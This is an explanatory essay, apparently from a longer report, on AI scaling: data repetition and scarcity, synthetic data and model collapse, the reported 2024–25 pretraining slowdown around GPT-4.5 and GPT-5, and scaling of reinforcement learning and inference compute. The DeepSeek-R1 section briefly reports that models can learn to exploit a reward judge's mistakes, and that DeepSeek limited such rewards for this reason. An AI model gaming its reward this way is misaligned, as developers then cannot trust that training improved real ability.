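Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, but going beyond 40 passes adds almost nothing. In the largest direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that replacing up to half of the text with computer code did not worsen performance on 19 language tasks. They concluded that a developer could double a dataset by adding code and then train on it four times, for eight times as many useful tokens.

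Later experiments are less kind to heavy repetition. The 2023 formula can't describe a loss that rises with more passes, although some of the 2023 runs did get worse, and Kim and colleagues point out that the fit left most of those out. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value but add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

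L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. They tested their law by training the models that it and its rivals recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 law called for 950 million parameters and 7 passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. A fuller version of the new law called for 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which gave 17.7.

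In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text instead of using a fitted law. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, compared with about 25 under the 2023 formula. After five to six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, the text is worth a little over three times a single pass, so only the lower end of Epoch's allowance of three to five looks reasonable.

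These results also explain why studies have reached different conclusions about whether repeating text harms large models. When the amount of text was fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. A company that has run out of new text and keeps enlarging its models is in the first situation.

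### Fixed text and ample compute

If compute keeps growing and text doesn't, a developer can look for the best model that a given body of text allows, however much compute it takes. Kim and colleagues studied a small version of this problem with 200 million tokens of web text. The usual approach soon failed. More passes over the text eventually made a 300-million-parameter model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

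Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, helped. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its training text. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew. Lovelace and colleagues likewise found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Ensembling averages the predictions of several separately trained models. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than Kim and colleagues expected from a single model of unlimited size.

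They express the gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. Weight decay and larger models gave a factor of 2.29, and adding ensembles raised it to 5.17. Both figures are for hypothetical models of unlimited size, and the second also assumes an unlimited number of them. The best single model they trained reached 2.09, and the best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75. A smaller model trained partly on the output of an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so the final model need not take much compute to run.

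Training those five models, even at eight passes each, takes more than 5,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same 200 million tokens, so a developer already using 10²⁷ FLOP could not get much of that gain. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict from the trend that the gains will persist with more, but the usable web is tens of thousands of times larger than their largest dataset. They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency when a model continued its training on mathematics, where an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained on 73 billion. Part of that gain came from better settings. On the same 4 billion tokens, the ensemble beat the default by ten points, and a smaller batch size alone accounted for about four of them.

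Changing what the model learns to predict may help too. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage, so it has different tokens to predict on each pass over the same text. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that next-token models do better near the compute-optimal point, but diffusion models overtake them when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, saw the same crossover. Their diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook a matched next-token model after about 150 passes over 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total.

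It is unclear how much of this is due to diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to hiding random tokens and reports that next-token models match it with suitable regularization. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to next-token models helped but didn't close the gap. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens in the input of an ordinary next-token model and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The gain is modest, but the method requires no change to the network and no extra compute when the model is used. Comparisons like these also depend on tuning. According to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), earlier advice on training with limited text was suboptimal because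 it came from experiments that kept the same training settings at every scale.

### Text written by models

Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Whether model-generated text is useful for training depends on how developers produce it and what other data they mix it with.

The main worry is model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and gradually loses information about the original data. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If the next model trains only on those documents, the fact is permanently lost. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts research published in 2024 showing that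 models trained this way progressively lose information about the real data.

That result assumes that generated text replaces human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the collapse did not occur. Other work described in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* adds only the newest model's output to the real data, and finds that this is safe if the generated share is small. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable with purely synthetic data and possible with even a small synthetic share. The findings differ partly because the papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit over generations, while the review counts any worsening over time. A company that keeps its human text can avoid unlimited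 error growth and still get a worse model than if it had added the same amount of fresh human text instead of generated text.

Training on generated text can also improve a model. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens and trained a fresh model of the same size on the mixture. The new model clearly outperformed the first. No new information about the world had been added, so the gain must have come from better use of the existing text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that such self-training adds nothing on top of ensembling, but that rephrasing the original documents lowers the estimated best loss of an ensemble by at least 0.12. When the model doing the rephrasing has been trained on far more text, however, some of the gain may come from knowledge it passes on, which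 wouldn't help a developer at the frontier.

Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it, as in mathematics, coding and games, because the checker supplies information the model lacked. In its 2024 update, Epoch considered the benefits of synthetic data reliable only in narrow areas like these.

### Paying for more, or changing the recipe

The supply of data limits scaling in the strict sense but does not stop it outright. One pass over about 100 trillion usable tokens supports a compute-optimal run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and repeating the text raises that to about 3 × 10²⁸. Beyond that point, a developer can still add parameters without adding text. At 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, the refitted Chinchilla formula puts the loss about 0.023 above its floor, with 0.013 due to limited model size and 0.010 to limited text. Unlimited parameters would remove only the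 first part. With unlimited fresh text, the same reduction would take about 80 times the compute. This is close to Epoch's estimate that adding parameters alone is worth two orders of magnitude of compute before the gains level off. The loss and compute calculations both extend the formula far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

Developers could pay people to write more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social platforms hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

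Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects that synthetic and multimodal data can overcome the shortage, even for models trained with 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time. That is a reasonable expectation, but it depends on changing how models are trained. Giving a new method more compute once it works is scaling in the broad sense, but finding the method takes research. The largest data-efficiency gains so far come from experiments with at most 10 billion unique tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the usable text on the web.

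## The reported slowdown of pretraining in 2024 and 2025

Within one week in November 2024, three news organizations reported that the leading AI companies were gaining less than they had hoped from larger models. The reports were about pretraining, so they concern scaling in the strict sense. Nearly all the evidence came from anonymous insiders, and none of it included a loss figure.

### Orion, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

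The Information, a technology news site, first reported on Orion, which OpenAI intended as the successor to GPT-4. Employees who had tried Orion said it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes a passage in which one of them said Orion might not beat older models at coding. OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* recounts that the company had set up a team to deal with the shortage and had trained Orion partly on the output of GPT-4 and o1. One employee worried that this made Orion resemble the older models.

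According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, staff also said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The other three quarters added little, but they amounted to only a fourfold increase in training, and under a power law most of a run's improvement comes early.

Bloomberg followed with a story that NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Two people said Orion had missed OpenAI's target and did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training. Three people said the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. The release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped, and one person said the model beat its predecessor on tests, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. Google said it was pleased with its progress, and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic referred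 Bloomberg to a podcast in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

Similar trouble at three companies is stronger evidence of a slowdown than trouble at one. But all these people were comparing a model with what their company had hoped for, and those hopes may have been unrealistic. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, and a model can match that prediction exactly and still disappoint people who use it to write code.

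### Sutskever's two statements

Ilya Sutskever was one of the best-known advocates of scaling at OpenAI before he left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). He also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever" and that his company was working on an alternative, which he wouldn't describe. Obsolete pointed out that he had a commercial interest in this view because his company had much less money than its rivals.

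In December, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver, Sutskever said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end." His argument this time was that compute keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet," as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He compared data to a fossil fuel and said the field had reached peak data. He also said that existing data could still take AI further, according to a news report reprinted by Low (2024).

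He gave Reuters no figures to support his claim about existing results, and the claim he made in Vancouver was a forecast without a date. Villalobos and colleagues had put the median year for using up the stock of public text at 2028, so even a real shortage of text might not explain why models disappointed in 2024. Specific kinds of text may have run short sooner. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on.

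### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. By the company's convention, an increase of one in a GPT model's number means about 100 times more compute, so an increase of half means about ten times more. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the company projected each model's performance from all earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 performed as expected for a model with that number. Asked whether returns were tailing off, he said, "No, we are seeing the same returns."

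The team made a similar claim in a recorded discussion of the training, quoted by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. They said that test loss had again fallen predictably, and that they still preferred to measure it on OpenAI's internal code, as with GPT-4. One speaker said the small further reduction in loss had brought more common sense and a better grasp of nuance. Lockwood thought the model was "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws," mainly because so few people cared about it. He and the team can both be right, since he was judging the product and they were describing the loss. OpenAI did not publish the predicted or actual loss at the time, so outsiders could not check the team's claim.

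OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) includes these scores. GPT-4o was the company's standard model at the time, and o3-mini was a small model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
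| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table. Its largest gains were in science and mathematics, and it made them without long reasoning. Its clearest lead over both other models was in factual knowledge, which fits the suspicion that much of the remaining reducible loss comes from obscure facts. But a much smaller model easily beat it at mathematics and coding, and testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's only 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question.

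GPT-4.5 was also very expensive. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Lockwood puts at 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. A month and a half after the launch, the company announced that it would retire the model. The blogger tmychow adds in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4 had looked like a leap because people compared it with GPT-3.5, whereas improved models had come out during the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When GPT-4.5 launched, the public had already seen many of the gains that a direct comparison with the original GPT-4 would have shown.

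### A smaller run for GPT-5

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Under the old convention, it would have used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less, which would make it the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the exact amounts are uncertain.

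The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So GPT-5 shows that OpenAI moved its compute elsewhere, but not how much a larger pretraining run would have improved the model, which a strict test of scaling would need to measure.

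### Did the scaling law fail?

The known power laws have always predicted diminishing returns from scaling, so the useful question, as Gwern notes in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, is whether results have become worse than those laws predict. Nothing published in 2024 or 2025 showed this. The anonymous accounts described model quality. The only people who described the loss said it was on target, but they worked for the company selling the model.

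A test by tmychow is the closest thing to an outside check. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and probably trained with much the same recipe. Tmychow fitted a line relating their benchmark scores to their pretraining compute and extended it to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's compute was estimated at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based partly on reports that it had 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, and the figure used for GPT-4.5 is ten times that. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the line. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in returns, but weaker evidence that the scaling law held, because OpenAI's later training stages may have been better than Meta's and raised the scores.

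A milder version of the explanation is that OpenAI could no longer follow the compute law because it didn't have enough text. In the discussion that Lockwood quotes, a team member said that research up to GPT-4 had mostly been limited by compute, but that from GPT-4.5 on, data was the tighter limit for some kinds of text. The joint formulas for size and data predict poorer returns when data is short, so a slowdown for this reason would be consistent with the scaling laws.

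If the scaling law had failed, larger pretraining runs in 2026 should have had higher loss than forecast, and even companies with plenty of chips should have avoided such runs. If the slowdown came from a shortage of training text, gains in 2026 should have come mostly from models learning more from each token. The GPT-4.5 team expected such improvements to accumulate, "10% here, 20% there."

### Small returns by construction

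Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the laws held but were never as encouraging as people thought. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under the 2020 law, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows that fast. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord writes that in any other field, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take a constant need for such increases as a sign that things were going badly.

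AI progressed impressively over time even though the scaling laws show poor, if predictable, returns to each unit of compute. Ord attributes this to AI's low initial cost, which let companies multiply their spending thousands of times before it became unaffordable. The payoff, perhaps the automation of much of human work, might still justify the cost.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but his choice of accuracy measure makes the returns look about as bad as possible, because halving the loss is already a very large improvement. He also faults the Chinchilla results because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a power law, but the irreducible loss accounts for a bend like that.

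The refitted Chinchilla formula gives an idea of what OpenAI could have expected. Extrapolated far beyond its data, it predicts that a compute-optimal model would have a loss of about 1.90 with GPT-4's estimated compute and 1.87 with ten times as much. The formula gives an equally small difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, which came with a clear gain in test scores. A company could pay for a tenfold increase in compute, get the loss it had forecast and still have trouble selling the result at ten times the price. Of the explanations on offer, this one best fits the reception of GPT-4.5, and it doesn't require the scaling law to have failed.

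It implied further small, predictable gains in 2026 for as long as spending kept multiplying. In February 2026, Ord said in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that he was neutral on whether the official laws would continue to hold. He thought adding chips was becoming less effective at producing more useful models through pretraining, and that the same would soon be true of RL and inference. He expected perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027.

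### Too few chips

OpenAI may not have had enough chips to train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. The estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* come mostly from Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The H100 is about three times as good, so using 100 times the compute in the same period would take roughly 800,000 H100s. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, somewhat less than 100 times GPT-4, would have needed at least 200,000 chips and used about half the company's supply for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also has to serve its users and run experiments.

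Few sites could hold such a run, either. OpenAI had already had to train GPT-4.5 across several computing clusters because no single one was big enough. A hundredfold step every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. A step of that size every three years might be feasible, since it would require nearly fivefold growth each year.

The compute shortage explains why nobody had trained a successor to GPT-4 with a hundred times the compute, but not why Orion disappointed after a tenfold increase. The shortage also partly reflected priorities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the company had chips but thought it had better uses for them.

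Training runs should have started growing again as new data centers opened, but You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. A year without a large gain from pretraining would therefore be weak evidence about whether the scaling law still held.

### A cheaper way to improve

According to Epoch AI, until 2024 companies typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all later training. Researchers then found ways to improve models' reasoning with more reinforcement learning. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the much larger amount used for pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model trained with the new methods, using $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, could match an earlier one that used $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining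 is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have enough time, compute for experiments or suitable training tasks, and was under heavy pressure from competitors. You believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which he calls "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

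This is the best explanation of GPT-5's smaller training run, and it implies that the pause in pretraining was temporary. By one estimate, companies were increasing their RL compute tenfold every four months. If RL started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected RL's advantage to last not much more than a year from September 2025, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Tmychow also expected pretraining to return, because a larger model needs fewer reasoning tokens to reach the same answer and so at some point becomes cheaper to serve.

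### Large models as teachers

The research firm SemiAnalysis denied in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Opus had failed. It said the model had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Anthropic had a reason to do this, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Timothy B. Lee replied in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* that Opus could have both failed and been used this way. He argued that if Opus had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic would have sold it at whatever price covered its costs. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model, so customers would evidently pay for something much better.

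In January 2025, Amodei wrote that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He has an interest in his company's image, but a direct denial from its chief executive outweighs an unsourced claim, at least for that model. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI described new techniques for training larger models on data from smaller ones, the reverse of the process Amodei denied.

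The idea may still apply elsewhere, and it complicates Epoch AI's comparison. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the small one's total. If the idea is right, companies in 2026 were still training very large models while selling mostly smaller ones, and the compute used to train the products they sold would understate how much the companies still relied on large-scale pretraining.

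## Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

OpenAI shifted compute from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. This training produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so it also gives developers a reason to use more compute at inference. Using more compute for RL or inference is not scaling in the strict sense. Whether the gains count as scaling in the broad sense depends on how much came from compute rather than better methods.

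### How a model learns from its own attempts

OpenAI has published few details of its method. The fullest early account is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone, starting from a pretrained model and giving it no worked solutions to imitate. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens of reasoning and answer.
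2. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against a set of tests. It gave a reward for a correct result and another for using the required layout.
3. The program subtracted the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward and divided by their standard deviation.
4. An update made the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

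If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring any reward for layout. Each right attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek also limited how much a single update could change a token's probability, and penalized the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

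R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches without being shown how. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt and the score jumped, so some of the improvement depended on extra thinking time.

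DeepSeek didn't use a second neural network to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because in long training runs a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. R1-Zero was weak at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added training on example answers and a second RL stage that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. It used those preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit them if they were used for longer.

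### How little each attempt teaches

If the model succeeds with probability p, a right-or-wrong verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information on average. This is one bit at a success rate of 50% but only 0.08 bits at 1%. The model may have written thousands of tokens to earn that verdict, and the verdict doesn't identify which of them mattered. A sound step in a failed attempt becomes less probable along with the mistake that followed it. Only over many attempts do such errors average out. Scoring an attempt before it ends would help, which is the appeal of the value functions that Sutskever discussed in 2025.

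Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of a pretraining run. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less. For software tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is 100 times larger.

Ord's estimate for pretraining is reasonable as a measure of surprise, since Chinchilla's refitted loss of 1.97 nats is 2.8 bits. But most of that surprise comes from unpredictable details of the text that would be of no general use to learn. Only about 0.16 nats, or 0.23 bits, was above the estimated minimum loss. Counting only that part reduces the 30,000-fold gap to about 2,300-fold. Ord also cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit could provide more than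 one bit per attempt.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. The verdicts on its answers carried at most one bit each, or 5.3 million bits in total, which pretraining would provide in about 2 million tokens by Ord's estimate. This small amount of information raised the model's AIME score fivefold, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of what the model needed.

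### Thinking longer instead of training a larger model

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two graphs of its AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. On each graph, the points lay close to a straight line when compute was plotted on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the graphs. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems on a single attempt and o1 solved 74.4%. Taking a majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

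A month earlier, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had measured how far inference compute can replace model size. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise their own answers or to judge steps in a solution, so that a search could pursue the promising ones. Revision worked better on easy problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems could benefit more from trying different approaches. The usual method is to generate many independent answers and keep the best-scoring one. Choosing the method according to difficulty matched its performance with about a quarter of the compute. That saving ignores the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

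They also compared the model with one about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. Lifetime compute is again 6NX + 2NY, for X training tokens and Y tokens generated in use, and a model M times larger takes M times as much. For the same total, the smaller model can therefore generate

M + 3(M − 1)X/Y

times as many tokens. With M = 14, this is about 400 times as many if Y is a tenth of X, 53 times if the two are equal and 18 times if Y is ten times X. The more people use a model, the less extra thinking each answer can have before a larger model becomes the better buy.

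A smaller model given extra thinking time outperformed a larger one on easy and intermediate questions, and on some hard ones when the amount of inference was small compared with pretraining. The extra time barely helped on the hardest questions, where more pretraining was the better use of compute. Inference compute could substitute for pretraining mainly on questions the smaller model already had some chance of answering correctly.

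### A scaling law with a ceiling

The o1 graphs showed a trend but gave outsiders no formula for extending it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provided the first systematic one, after experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia GB200 chips. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they fit

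R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that are correct after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, a run with half of C_mid gets 20% of the possible gain, one with twice C_mid gets 80%, and one with ten times C_mid gets 99%.

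This is an S-shaped curve, unlike the power laws for pretraining loss. Progress is slow, then fast, then slow again as the score nears its limit. The team tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters, using results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 50,000. The formula predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual curve leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points predicted that the model would eventually get everything right. Leaving out more of the early points lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but didn't change the S-curve's.

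When C is far above C_mid, the formula becomes approximately A − K/C^B, where K is a constant. This has the same form as a pretraining law with a floor, so the two differ mostly at lower compute. The floor on pretraining loss is supposed to be a property of the text, while the ceiling in RL also depends on the model and the training method, and researchers can raise it.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
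|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model (17 billion active parameters) instead of an 8-billion dense one | Much higher | Passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each batch | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe | Little change in the final recipe for the 8-billion model |
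| Newer formula for turning rewards into updates | Much higher in an early recipe | Faster in the final recipe |
| Less idle time between writing attempts and learning from them | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalizing rewards | About the same | Little change |

Whether a design choice affects the ceiling or how quickly training approaches it depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones, so a forecast of the whole curve helps developers choose between them.

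The evidence covers a modest range. The main test extended to twice the compute used for fitting, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Runs with small batches kept improving on the held-out problems but stagnated on outside benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers this work, describes model size as the most influential way to scale RL. Pretraining therefore still matters, because a larger pretrained model raises what later RL can achieve.

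### Ord's estimate of the cost

Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* used OpenAI's graphs to argue that RL scales poorly. A fuller version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, followed the next month. On the o1 graphs, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more RL. This is consistent with a later OpenAI graph covering o1 and its successor o3, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

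He then estimated how much more RL compute another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take. Earlier studies had found that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, the jump needs 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Small errors can change this estimate greatly because they affect the exponent. If the RL line were two-thirds as steep as the inference line instead of half, the jump would need about 30,000 times more.

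Like Epoch AI, Ord thought scaling up RL had been cheap because companies started with so little of it. Raising RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% increases the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. In October, Ord expected that companies could afford one more tenfold increase, and in November he allowed for one or two. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year in November 2026. At that rate, a company that spent most of its budget on RL would need about 20 months for each tenfold increase, if the price of computing stayed the same.

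If RL becomes too expensive to scale, developers can only scale inference, and its costs recur with every answer. Ord estimates that an early reasoning model from Anthropic got most of its advantage from using about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. He also thinks longer reasoning gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, so developers may be losing the ability to make models more intelligent by adding compute.

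### How long the inference burden lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference often beats more RL on tasks a model can already solve, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

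The price of a given level of performance falls as smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, reasoning becomes more concise, and chips improve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen rapidly. Epoch AI warns, though, that small models trained this way tend to be more brittle than their scores suggest, so the price of dependable work may be falling more slowly. Companies at the frontier will still have to pay the high initial price for each new level of performance. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to raise that price while ordinary users move to cheaper models that soon catch up.

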